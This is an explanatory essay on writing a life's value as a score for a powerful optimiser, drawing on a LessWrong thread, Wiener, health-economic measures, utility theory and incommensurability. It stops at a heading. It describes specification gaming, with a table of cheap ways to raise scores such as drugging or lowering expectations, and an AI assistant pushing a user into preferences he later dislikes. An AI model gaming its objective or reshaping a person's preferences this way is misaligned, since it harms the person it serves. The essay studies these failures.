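# Asking a powerful optimiser for the best life: writing a wish as a score, and what goes wrong when the score is maximised

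## What is the wish, and what kind of machine would grant it?

An optimiser is any process that searches a set of candidates for one that does well on some measure. A satellite navigation device, for example, searches the routes between two towns for the one with the shortest driving time. An accountant looking for the lowest lawful tax bill is also an optimiser and so, in a looser sense, is natural selection. Anyone who uses an optimiser on purpose has to supply the measure, and measures usually leave something out. A driver who asks for the shortest time may end up on a farm track. Such an omission is a nuisance when the search is weak and the task is small, but it matters much more when the search is very powerful and the task concerns a person's whole life.

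### The box and the request

Someone made that larger request in a discussion under *Asking Precise Questions*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post starts from an Isaac Asimov story in which machines do all the technical thinking and people only have to find questions for them. It then describes a box "as smart as a million Einsteins" who cooperate for a century on every question. The box can solve only precisely stated problems. It can handle "find the values of these ten parameters that best explain this data", but not "analyse the result of this experiment". In general, the user writes a scoring program, which takes an input and returns a number, and the box searches for the best-scoring input it can find.

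The post distinguishes a user who gets one question from a user with unlimited access. Its author doubted that a single question could solve any real problem facing humanity, but conceded that this might be a failure of creativity. A commenter pointed out that the limit is less strict than it sounds, because a user can combine a million questions into one by adding up a million component scores. The user still can't follow up, which is a serious loss when the request is about a life, because nobody can rewrite the score after seeing a bad first answer.

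The wish came from a commenter who proposed writing the most comprehensive quality-of-life scoring system they could, then asking the box for the steps that would maximise their score over their lifetime. Another participant replied that the commenter would have to describe precisely their own existence, the steps they can perform and every quality-of-life measure, and would also have to choose measures "whose blind optimization is good".

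The proposer argued that having the box removes every demand except the last. Nobody has to teach the box the rules of Go, programming, or the proposer's own character, as long as the test condition refers to those things concretely. The proposer admitted that this somewhat abused the hypothetical, and agreed that the remaining demand was "a pretty tall order", especially because of the blind optimisation. Still, they thought writing the measures down would probably be worth doing even without the box.

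### What the box receives and what the person wants

The scoring function, or score, is the program the user hands over; call it S. It takes a candidate and returns a number. The candidate set, X, is everything the optimiser may choose from, which here means every sequence of steps that someone could tell the person to take. The request is then

x\* = argmax S(x), over all x in X

which says that x\* is the candidate with the highest score. (If several candidates tie for first place, the formula allows any of them.) The person who makes the wish wants something different, namely a life x for which V(x) is high. V is the true value: how good that life would really be for that person, whether or not anyone can write it down. V appears nowhere in the formula. If S and V ranked all lives in the same order, the difference would be harmless, since the winner on one would be the winner on the other.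 The whole difficulty lies in how far the two rankings come apart, and where.

A proxy is a score that people use in place of the true value because they cannot state or measure it directly. A small example from the same thread is METEOR, a formula for grading machine translations. One commenter worried that the meaning of "translate" is complicated and varies from person to person, especially with poems and puns. Another replied that METEOR exists to give the word a meaning that fits human intuitions fairly well, though not perfectly. People who use METEOR know that a high score is not the same as a good translation, but they use it because a computer can calculate it.

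Blind optimisation means maximising the score with no regard to anything the score leaves out, including what its author meant. A blind optimiser need not be stupid or hostile. One reader of the post suggested asking the box for a small, fast algorithm that finds short formal proofs of important theorems. A second reader expected the output to be horribly strange, with valid proofs that no mathematician could follow, perhaps including a hundred pages on the Riemann Hypothesis that would be harder to understand than the hypothesis is to prove directly. Another cited the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra solved largely by automated proving systems, and recalled that it took about two years for someone to present the proof in a form people could understand. Such proofs would all be correct and found without any cheating, but S measures the length of a valid proof, while people mostly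 want to understand the mathematics.

The argmax formula also slightly overstates what the box can do. A million Einsteins working for a century will find a candidate with a very high score, but not necessarily the highest. An unbounded optimiser is an idealised version that finds the highest-scoring candidate however hard the search. This ideal is useful because it rules out a poor search as the reason for a bad answer, so the fault must lie in the request.

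### Literal-minded magic

The hazard appears in folklore long before computers. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The sorcerer's apprentice set a broom to carrying water and had no charm to stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the lesson to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

Wiener observed that such tales assume magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. In one of Wiener's own examples, a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points while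 the country fails to survive, because the game's rules for winning do not match what the country actually wants.

Wiener warned that the purpose we give a machine had better be the one we really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". He also warned about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene in time. This second warning applies less well to the box, because the box produces a list of steps that the person can read, distrust and throw away. The chance to reject the plan is a real safeguard when the list is short, but a weaker one when the plan runs for decades and rests on reasoning the person cannot follow. Wiener expected that people might understand how a machine had done a task only long after it had finished. By 1964, in a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he was describing something very close to the box: "an inexorable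 machine of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

### What counts as a precise question

The box requires only that a request be precisely formulated, so it matters what that means. One participant in the thread complained that nobody has a precise definition of "precisely formulated". Another thought there was an easy one, which is that you can write the request as an input tape to a universal Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape of symbols and can run any program that an ordinary computer can. In other words, a request is precise if somebody could turn it into code.

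One objection was that a tape written for one universal machine is gibberish on another. But translating between machines takes a fixed amount of effort, so the choice of machine hardly matters. Another objection was that a program is not, by itself, a question. The post's convention is to treat the program as a score and ask for an input that scores well.

Even a precise wish may not get an answer. If a user asks for the shortest program that does some complicated job, some of the shorter candidates will run forever without printing anything, but nobody can prove that they never stop. Nobody can therefore certify which program is the shortest. Limiting the running time solves this problem. The wish for a good life avoids it if the plans have a maximum length and the scoring program always halts, because then there are finitely many plans and at least one has the top score.

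A request for a program that beats one particular Go program, even with a nine-stone handicap, qualifies. The score is easy to describe, since it is the share of games the candidate wins against that opponent under the rules. "Find me a program that plays Go well" does not qualify. Perfect play is a well-specified concept, as one reader pointed out, but playing well is not the same as playing perfectly. Wiener had made a similar point about checkers and chess, where the theoretically perfect policy need not be the best one against a fallible opponent, and good players exploit their opponent's habits. Someone who asks for a program that plays well may want perfection, wins against the local club, or just an enjoyable evening. The box cannot start on that request, or on "Make my life go well", until the user has decided what "well" means.

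The Go example also helps settle the disagreement over the four demands. The scoring program for the Go request contains the rules of the game and the complete opponent, so the user has already supplied them and nobody has to teach them to the box. A scoring program for lives would likewise have to take a list of steps and work out what would happen to this particular person if she followed them. One commenter allowed that a precise request need not arrive fully coded, so long as the translation into code exists and involves no intractable step "like simulating a human that we haven't uploaded" (copied into a computer). A quality-of-life score seems to need that step or a cruder substitute. On the strict rules, the sceptic was right and all four demands stand. The proposer can reduce them to one only by assuming a more capable box, with knowledge of the world and the person already built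 in. That box is still worth considering, because even its owner must choose measures that still work under blind optimisation.

One participant guessed that unlimited access would, past some tipping point, make the measures easier to write, because the answers to precise questions would widen the range of things people can describe precisely. Another recalled Robert Sheckley's story "Ask a Foolish Question", about an oracle that will answer anything. Its moral is that anyone who knows precisely what to ask is already most of the way to the answer. This is false for Go, where the winning condition fits on a page but gives almost no guidance on how to win. It is closer to the truth for a life, where much of the difficulty is in working out what to ask.

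A precise question can still have an answer that nobody can check. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a genie that takes only NP questions, which are roughly those where a correct answer comes with evidence that a person can verify in reasonable time. His examples include where to find intact DNA of non-avian dinosaurs and where the remains of Malaysia Flight 370 lie. A person can check the genie's answers to these by going to look. Someone given a life plan by the box can confirm its score by running S on it, but that doesn't show that no other plan scores higher. They can find out how well the plan does on V only by living it.

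### How hard the box searches

One quantity is still missing: how strongly the search selects for a high score. This is optimisation pressure, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure it in *Optimization*, another LessWrong essay. Count all the possible states. Count those that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser actually produced. Divide the second number by the first, which gives the chance that a random pick would have done equally well. Then take the reciprocal and its logarithm to base 2:

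bits = log₂ (number of candidates ÷ number that score at least as high as the one found)

Suppose someone draws a million candidates at random and keeps the best. The winner will typically be in about the top millionth of the whole set, which corresponds to about 20 bits of optimisation pressure, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each further bit requires doubling the number of candidates.

As a crude illustration, suppose a life plan consists of one yes-or-no choice a day for fifty years. That makes about 18,000 choices and 2 to the power of 18,000 possible plans, so picking out the best one takes about 18,000 bits. If a million Einsteins each inspected one plan a minute, nonstop for a century, they would cover about 5 × 10¹³ plans. Their search would supply only about 46 bits, and the rest would have to come from knowing where to look. Engineers rely on such knowledge too. Yudkowsky's example is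 the Toyota Corolla, whose designers did not find its vanishingly rare arrangement of roughly 10²⁹ atoms by trying arrangements at random.

One commenter objected to this measure because, if you ignore time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing by the resources used if the aim is to measure intelligence. For the wish, the undivided figure is more relevant because the person has to live with the plan, whatever resources the box used to find it. The number of bits also depends on how one counts the candidates, and Yudkowsky accepted that no one can measure optimisation exactly outside small, formal domains. The figure of 18,000 therefore gives only a rough sense of scale.

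More important for the person making the wish, the count depends on a ranking, and the box ranks plans by S. Forty-six bits of optimisation on S guarantee nothing about V. If S and V were unrelated, the winning plan would have no more true value, on average, than a plan picked at random. A sensible score is related to V, at least among the ordinary lives its author had in mind, but nothing confines a search this strong to those lives, and a proxy that works well among them can fail once it is maximised.

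## How do existing measures put a number on a life?

Health economists, psychologists and the World Health Organization (WHO) have built measures that turn all or part of a life into numbers. Decision theorists have a standard method for combining several numbers into one. Any of these could serve as the quality-of-life score S, or as part of it. The measures count different things, partly because people disagree about what makes a life good for the person living it.

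### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use the word "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute points out in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) that wealth does not qualify, because money is good only for what it brings. A score that counted the bank balance directly would reward the box for money the person never spends.

Theories of what makes a life go well are usually divided into three families, as the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for her even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, but Parfit's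 three families are enough to sort the measures below.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses awkward cases for each theory. One case against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, without your knowing they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine may be useful even if it is false.

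Parfit's imaginary drug is an objection to desire theories. The drug gives no pleasure, but every morning it creates a strong craving, which another free dose satisfies. If well-being is simply the number and strength of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would greatly improve a person's life. A desire theorist can give priority to wishes about one's life as a whole, or to the wishes one would have if fully informed. But in 1971 John Rawls had already imagined a brilliant, fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be her best life.

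An objective list avoids these cases, but it may include things the person doesn't care about. It also has to be complete: a list of only friendship and pleasure is wrong if knowledge makes people better off too. Philosophers have no agreed way to tell when a list is complete, which matters to a drafter who wants the most comprehensive score possible.

### Years multiplied by health

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, multiplies length of life by a number for its quality. One year in full health is one QALY. Ten years in a state worth 0.7 come to 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, compares treatments by their cost per QALY gained. (NICE also gives later years somewhat less weight than earlier ones, which this sum ignores.)

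The 0.7 usually comes from a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L. People rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at one of five levels of severity. Five levels on five dimensions give 5⁵ = 3,125 health states, from 11111 (no problems) to 55555. A table called a value set then assigns each state a number, with full health at 1, death at 0 and negative numbers for states that people consider worse than death.

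Since 27 August 2026, NICE has used a new table of weights for adults, the UK EQ-5D-5L value set, on which the worst state scores −0.567, according to Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*. Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, derived the weights from interviews with 1,200 adults, each of whom valued ten health states by a method called time trade-off. If a respondent finds ten years in some state and seven years in full health equally good, the state is worth 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 to that respondent. For a state that seems worse than death, the interviewer adds ten years in full health before the ten years in that state, so that the respondent has something to give up. A respondent who finds five years in full health and that twenty-year life equally good values the state at (5 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.5.

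The respondents valued only 102 states, and a statistical model estimates values for the other three thousand or so. The basic version has 20 coefficients, one deduction for each of the four levels below "no problems" on each of the five dimensions. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, cites an estimate that fitting them takes about 1,000 people, because each interview yields so little information. The weights therefore describe the public on average. A cellist and a hill walker might disagree sharply about the loss of a hand, and neither is likely to match the average. Averages also differ between countries, and Canada, France, the Netherlands and Spain use their own value sets, as NICE notes in *The EQ-5D-5L* (2026).

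The choice of weights can change the score considerably. Cheng and colleagues scored the same answers to a 2017 health survey with the new UK table of weights and with an earlier one made for England. Among people who called their health very bad, the average was 0.243 on the UK table and 0.313 on the English one. Over ten years, those averages give about 2.4 and 3.1 QALYs. There is no outside standard to show which table is more accurate.

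Changing the scoring system also shifts decisions about treatment, even though the medicines stay the same. In an analysis that NICE reported, replacing the previous system with the new one raised the cost per QALY by an average of 59% for medicines that don't lengthen life. Lamb (2026) writes in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's trade body, that medicines that extend life tend to do better under the new system.

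The QALY has two other gaps as a score for the wish. In the 2017 survey, 44.6% of English adults reported no problems on any dimension. They already had the top score for quality, so the box could only make their lives longer. Adding up QALYs also ignores the order of events. Five years at 0.5 followed by five at 0.9 make 7 QALYs, and so do the same years in reverse, although some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines.

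The EQ-5D-5L combines two of the three theories. Its five dimensions form a short objective list, limited to health. Its weights come from preferences, as a desire theorist would want, but these are the preferences of a sample of the public rather than of the person whose health is being scored.

### Questions about a whole life

The WHO's questionnaires cover much more than health. Their designers define quality of life as a person's own perception of her position in life, given her culture and her goals, expectations, standards and concerns. *WHOQOL-BREF* (Harper, 1996) describes how fifteen centres around the world held discussions with patients, healthy people and health professionals, and pooled the resulting questions. A pilot version had 236 questions, the main version (the WHOQOL-100) has 100, and the short version (the WHOQOL-BREF) has 26.

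Two of those 26 questions concern quality of life and health in general. The other 24 cover one topic each, including sleep, self-esteem, sex, money, transport and whether life feels meaningful. Respondents think about the past two weeks and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The scorer reverses the scores for the three negatively worded questions and sorts the answers into four domains: physical health, psychological health, social relationships and environment.

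The social domain, for example, has three questions, about personal relationships, sex life and support from friends. Answers of 4, 3 and 5 have a mean of 4. Multiplying the mean by 4 gives 16 on a scale from 4 to 20, which converts to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Every question in a domain has the same weight, so in the environment domain, satisfaction with transport counts as much as feeling safe.

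The WHOQOL manual gives no formula for combining the four domain scores. Separate scores suit a doctor who wants to see which part of a patient's life an illness has damaged, but the box needs one number. A person who gives it the WHOQOL must decide how many points of social life make up for a lost point of physical health.

The list of topics resembles an objective list, but most of the answers record how the person feels about each topic. A rich woman who is dissatisfied with her house scores lower on housing than a poor one who likes hers. An objective list theorist might object that some conditions are bad even for people who have learned to put up with them. Someone closer to a desire theory would see the reliance on feelings as a strength, because it lets the person judge by her own standards.

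With the life-satisfaction ladder, people rate their lives directly with one number. The psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced it in the 1960s, and international surveys still use it. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. Each person decides what matters and how much, so the drafter doesn't have to list what matters or choose weights.

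If someone moves from step 6 to step 7 on the ladder, the score doesn't show whether her life improved or her idea of the best possible life became more modest. The step from 3 to 4 also may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9, although anyone who adds up ladder scores over the years has to assume it is. The ladder fits best with a desire theory that gives priority to wishes about one's life as a whole, because the respondent compares her life with the one she would most like to have.

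### Adding up moments

A ladder score is a judgement about a life, and people can be satisfied with lives that contain a lot of boredom and fatigue. Psychologists who want to know how people feel from hour to hour use experience sampling, in which a phone prompts participants at unpredictable moments to record what they are doing and how they feel. The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, is less intrusive. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, note what they were doing and with whom, and rate their feelings in each.

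An analyst can then weight each rating by how long it lasted. Suppose someone is awake for sixteen hours and rates her mood from 0 to 6. She spends eight hours at work at 3, an hour commuting at 2, four hours with friends at 5 and three hours reading at 4. Her average is (24 + 2 + 20 + 12) ÷ 16, or about 3.6. Spending two of her work hours with friends instead would raise it to about 3.9.

This method is close to Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, in which the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and how long it lasts. Its advantage is that it records feelings near the time they occur, without requiring anyone to sum up their life. But it gives an hour of writing a novel and an hour of only seeming to write one the same score if they feel the same, so a life in a perfect experience machine would get the highest possible score.

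The table below compares the measures. The last column is a forecast of where a search for high scores would start, not a description of how people ordinarily use these measures.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out | Cheapest way to raise the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALY with EQ-5D-5L | Years lived, weighted by five aspects of health | Friendship, freedom, achievement, the order of events | Add years in any state that scores above zero |
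| WHOQOL-BREF | Perceptions of 24 areas of life over two weeks | Trade-offs between the four domains; anything outside the list | Lower the person's expectations |
| Life-satisfaction ladder | Her life compared with the best she can imagine | What the judgement rests on | Shrink her idea of the best possible life |
| Experience sampling | Feelings at sampled moments | Whether the experiences are real or matter to her | Induce a constant pleasant mood with drugs |
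| Day reconstruction | Remembered feelings during yesterday's episodes | Reality, as above, and anything she forgets | Make her remember yesterday fondly |

### Combining several measures

A drafter might use all the measures in this table at once, or pick her own attributes. Either way, she needs a rule for combining them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard approach, multi-attribute utility theory, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Its four steps are to list the attributes, put each on a scale, find the weights, and check that the weighted scores can legitimately be added.

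Suppose she lists freedom from pain, friendship and worthwhile work. On each scale, 0 stands for the worst level she is considering and 1 for the best. For pain, 0 is constant severe pain and 1 is no pain. For friendship, 0 might be having no friends and 1 might be seeing several close friends every week. To place the levels in between, she finds the level she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between the worst and the best, and gives it 0.5. Having one close friend may already score above 0.5, so the score need not rise in proportion to the number of friends.

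To find the weight for pain, she compares a certain life with a gamble. The certain life has no pain, but it also has no friends and no worthwhile work. The gamble gives her the best level of everything with probability p and the worst level of everything otherwise. Since the best life scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the gamble has an expected score of p. If she is indifferent when p is 0.5, freedom from pain gets a weight of 0.5. Suppose the same question gives 0.3 for friendship and 0.2 for work. Writing h for freedom from pain, f for friendship and w for work, her score is

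S = 0.5h + 0.3f + 0.2w

Now she compares two plans. One is a demanding job in a distant city, with levels of 0.9 for freedom from pain, 0.4 for friendship and 0.8 for work. It scores 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.73. The other is a move closer to her friends, with levels of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. It scores 0.35 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.74, so it wins. If the weights for freedom from pain and friendship had been 0.52 and 0.28, the job would have won, by 0.740 to 0.736. Hardly anyone can state her weights to the second decimal place. In an ordinary choice this imprecision does little harm, because two plans with such close scores are probably about equally good for her.

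The formula also assumes that a change in friendship is worth the same whatever the levels of pain and work. This condition is called additive independence. She can test it by comparing two coin tosses, with work at its worst level in both. In the first toss, heads means no pain and close friends, while tails means constant pain and no friends. In the second, heads means no pain and no friends, while tails means constant pain and close friends. Both tosses give her an even chance of pain and an even chance of friends, so the additive formula scores them equally, at 0.4 each. If she prefers one toss to the other, the formula doesn't fit her preferences.

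Many people would have a preference. Someone in constant severe pain may get little from her friends because she can't attend to them. Suppose that moving from no friends to close friends is worth 0.3 to her when she is free of pain but only 0.05 when she is in constant pain. A score that fits is

S = 0.5h + 0.05f + 0.25hf + 0.2w

where the term hf is large only if both freedom from pain and friendship are high. The first coin toss now scores 0.4 and the second 0.275. (A person who needs her friends most when she is in pain would have the opposite preference, and the additive formula would be wrong for her as well.) The weighting questions would also have exposed the problem. Asked about friendship with pain and work at their worst, she would have given it 0.05, and her three weights would have summed to 0.75 instead of 1. The missing 0.25 is value that appears only when friendship and freedom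 from pain occur together.

Health economists face the same difficulty. The formula for the UK's original three-level EQ-5D mostly added up deductions, but it included an extra deduction for anyone at the worst level on any dimension. Cheng and colleagues report that critics still question whether the models' extrapolation from a sample of health states to the full set is justified.

Corrections of this kind multiply as the list grows. The 24 topics of the WHOQOL-BREF form 276 pairs, and if larger groups can interact too, there are almost 17 million combinations. Keeney and Raiffa offer a multiplicative formula that needs only one extra constant, but it assumes a particular pattern of interaction, which the drafter would have to check against her own preferences. So a comprehensive score can't just be a long weighted list. The method also assumes that the person can answer all these questions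 consistently.

### Everyone else

When applied to one person's life, all of these scores describe how that life goes for her, so other people count only through their effect on her. The WHOQOL-BREF includes her satisfaction with the support she gets from friends, but nothing about how those friends are doing. A plan that gets her promoted by ruining an innocent colleague scores as well as one that gets her promoted through honest work, provided she feels the same about both and suffers no consequences.

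This follows from the concept of well-being, which covers what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from what is morally good. Giving money to charity may be right, and may benefit the recipients, without necessarily benefiting the giver. In ordinary use the difference causes little trouble. A patient choosing between two painkillers can usually consider only herself, and NICE accounts for other people by comparing what the same money would do for other patients.

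Some theories of well-being partly account for other people. For Aristotle, acting virtuously is part of living well, so an Aristotelian would put virtue on the list. A desire theory counts her wish that her children should flourish. But a stranger whom she never meets or thinks about still has no weight of his own. If she wants the box to respect strangers, she must either add them to S as a separate attribute or remove plans that harm them from the candidate set. She then has to say who counts, what harm is, and how much of her own good she would give up to prevent it.

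### Ordinary options and extreme ones

People built these tools to compare drugs or to see whether patients improved during treatment. Rough weights are often good enough for this, because the options are fairly similar, a doctor can overrule a silly result, and nobody is searching through every possible life for one that the questionnaire scores higher than it deserves.

No one chose the weights in these measures with extreme options in mind. The QALY sets no limit on the number of years, so 80 years in full health make 80 QALYs, but 8,001 years in a state worth 0.01 make 80.01. Philosophers discuss a similar choice between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely conscious oyster that feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as you like. By Bentham's arithmetic, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. Some people accept this, but many would choose the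 human life however long the oyster lived. The time trade-off interviews can't settle the matter, because they cover decades at most.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes the same weakness in scores for whole populations. A fixed exchange rate between total and average well-being may seem sensible for today's population, but if new technology allows a vastly larger one, the total may grow so much that the average hardly affects the decision. Within a single life, the exchange rate between years and quality can fail in the same way once the box can add thousands of years.

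A drafter can try to avoid this by putting a ceiling on every attribute. The questionnaires already have ceilings, since nobody can answer higher than 5 or stand above step 10. But every life that reaches all the ceilings gets the same score, and the box may return any of them, including the one in which a drug makes her tick the top answer to every question. Without ceilings, she has to extend her scales to lives nobody has led and decide how much each further improvement is worth.

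## Does a person have a single ranking of lives to write down?

A drafter who tries to decide how much each further improvement is worth assumes she already has an answer to find. V, the true value of a life for the person who lives it, depends on a similar assumption, that there is a settled ranking of lives. If there isn't, S has nothing definite to approximate, and more careful drafting won't help.

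### When numbers can represent preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single set of numbers can represent a person's preferences. They considered preferences between gambles, where a gamble may give one outcome for certain or several outcomes with stated probabilities. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles A and B, she prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent.
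- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she likes some mixture of A and C exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both options carry the same fixed chance (short of certainty) of ending in some third outcome C instead.

If her preferences meet all four, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that

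she prefers A to B if and only if E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]

where E is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The numbers come from the same kind of gamble as the weights for pain and friendship, this time between the best life, set at 1, and the worst, set at 0. The utility of any other life is the chance of the best life that would make her indifferent between the gamble and that life. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, and independence lets her replace the life with the gamble wherever it appears in a larger gamble. If one career has a utility of 0.8 and another 0.6, a coin toss between them is worth the same to her as a 0.7 chance of the best life. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of the best life, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree in Celsius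 or Fahrenheit, but her preferences determine the rest of the scale.

If A is her present life plus £10, B is her present life and C is a life of torture, continuity requires her to accept some tiny risk of torture in exchange for £10. Many people would refuse, even though they risk death or serious injury for smaller gains when they cross busy roads.

The box has a finite list of plans, so a complete (no gaps) and transitive (no loops) ranking of them would be enough to pick a winner. Continuity and independence matter when she ranks lives instead and leaves a program to evaluate plans with uncertain results.

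The theorem doesn't show that anyone meets its conditions, or that u measures how good a life is. An addict with consistent preferences also has a utility function. A desire theorist might take that function as a first approximation to V, but a hedonist would judge the addict's life by how the addict feels.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument against treating the two careers as equally good. Suppose the law firm raises its offer slightly, making the legal career better than it was. If the two careers were exactly equally good before, the legal career must now be the better one. Yet someone who couldn't choose before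 the pay rise may well be unable to choose after it.

A single number per career cannot describe this person's preferences. If law and music both scored 0.74, any small improvement to one, such as a free umbrella from the law firm, would be enough to decide her choice.

Some philosophers reply that either one career is better or the two are equal, and she lacks the information to tell which. On this view, a complete V may exist even though she can't write it down. The box could help if she is missing facts about how each career would turn out, but not if she knows all that and still can't weigh music against law.

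John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. An earlier version of the entry, *Incommensurable Values* (2007), describes his picture, in which he compares a row of legal careers, from poor to splendid, with one fixed musical career. The musical career is better than the poor legal careers and worse than the splendid ones. For some legal careers in between, it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. A scoring program has to draw a sharp line somewhere among these careers, but the facts about them don't determine where it should go.

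Derek Parfit and James Griffin held that such options can be roughly rather than exactly equal, so that a slight improvement to one need not make it better than the other. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) goes further and defends a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, so if one small step can't make two artists incomparable, he is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Chang replies to Broome that a coin toss can settle a merely vague case by stipulation, but leaves something unresolved in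 some hard choices.

S will give an answer to comparisons that have none, unless the reply from ignorance is right. Raz thought such cases were common, but as Boot (2017) notes, he didn't think they prevented a justified choice. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a person need only choose an option that is not worse than any other. A box that followed Sen's rule would return every plan that no other plan beats, and the person would choose among them.

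A known hazard of Sen's rule is that a series of permissible swaps can leave someone worse off. She could swap the musical career for a slightly worse legal one, then swap that for a musical career slightly worse than the original, and so on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the remedy of never accepting an offer worse than something one has already turned down. The danger is smaller for someone who chooses a whole life plan once, but it returns if she asks for a new plan every year.

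### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment in which 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average winnings are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Later the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for. 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

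Suppose a student chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. A utility function for her would have to satisfy

u(safe bet) > u(long shot) = u($5) > u($3.50) = u(safe bet)

which is impossible, because the safe bet would have to be worth more than itself. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust far enough for the odds, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who were sceptical, repeated the test in 1979 with real money and still found the reversals.

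This is a problem for anyone who sets the weights in S by asking people about gambles or trade-offs, since another reasonable question might have produced different weights. But the bets in each pair were nearly equal in value, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people would reverse a preference for $400 over $4, or for an ordinary life over one of constant agony.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons instead of looking them up. In their account, a person judges the options by each value that seems relevant, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. Different questions may lead her to weigh them differently, so if she reverses a preference, it is not necessarily a random error around a fixed answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the point to conversations with AI systems, arguing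 that interaction helps form people's preferences as well as reveal them. If so, a long interview to find out what someone wants from life may change what she wants.

### The person who chooses and the person who lives with it

Even someone with clear and consistent preferences today will be older for most of the plan, and may want different things by then. One reason is that people's wants adjust to what is available to them, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both argued. A woman whose community has never let girls study may not want an education, and a score based on her wants would not rise if she got one. But this adaptation isn't always a distortion. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess may have found a real good, and it would be odd to say her new preference doesn't count.

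The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a more radical kind of change, in which an experience teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent may do both. Paul's example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say that they love it and would never go back, but they now judge by vampire standards. The standard method of decision requires you to put a value on life as a vampire before you choose, and Paul argues that you have no way to do so.

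One reply is that people can rely on testimony and statistics, as they do with other uncertain outcomes. The box would be a better guide still if it could predict how she would feel and what she would say after twenty years as a parent, because that would remove much of her ignorance. But it would not settle whether the parent's verdict should override that of the person who chose, when each prefers her own life. Paul suggests that someone might choose a transformative experience to discover who she will become, but a score for the quality of the resulting life would leave out that reason.

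The two verdicts can also conflict in more ordinary cases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would then become a poet who dislikes being one. An assistant that maximises Derek's present preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, although in the model his later self rates every period at −10.

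### Raising the score by changing the judge

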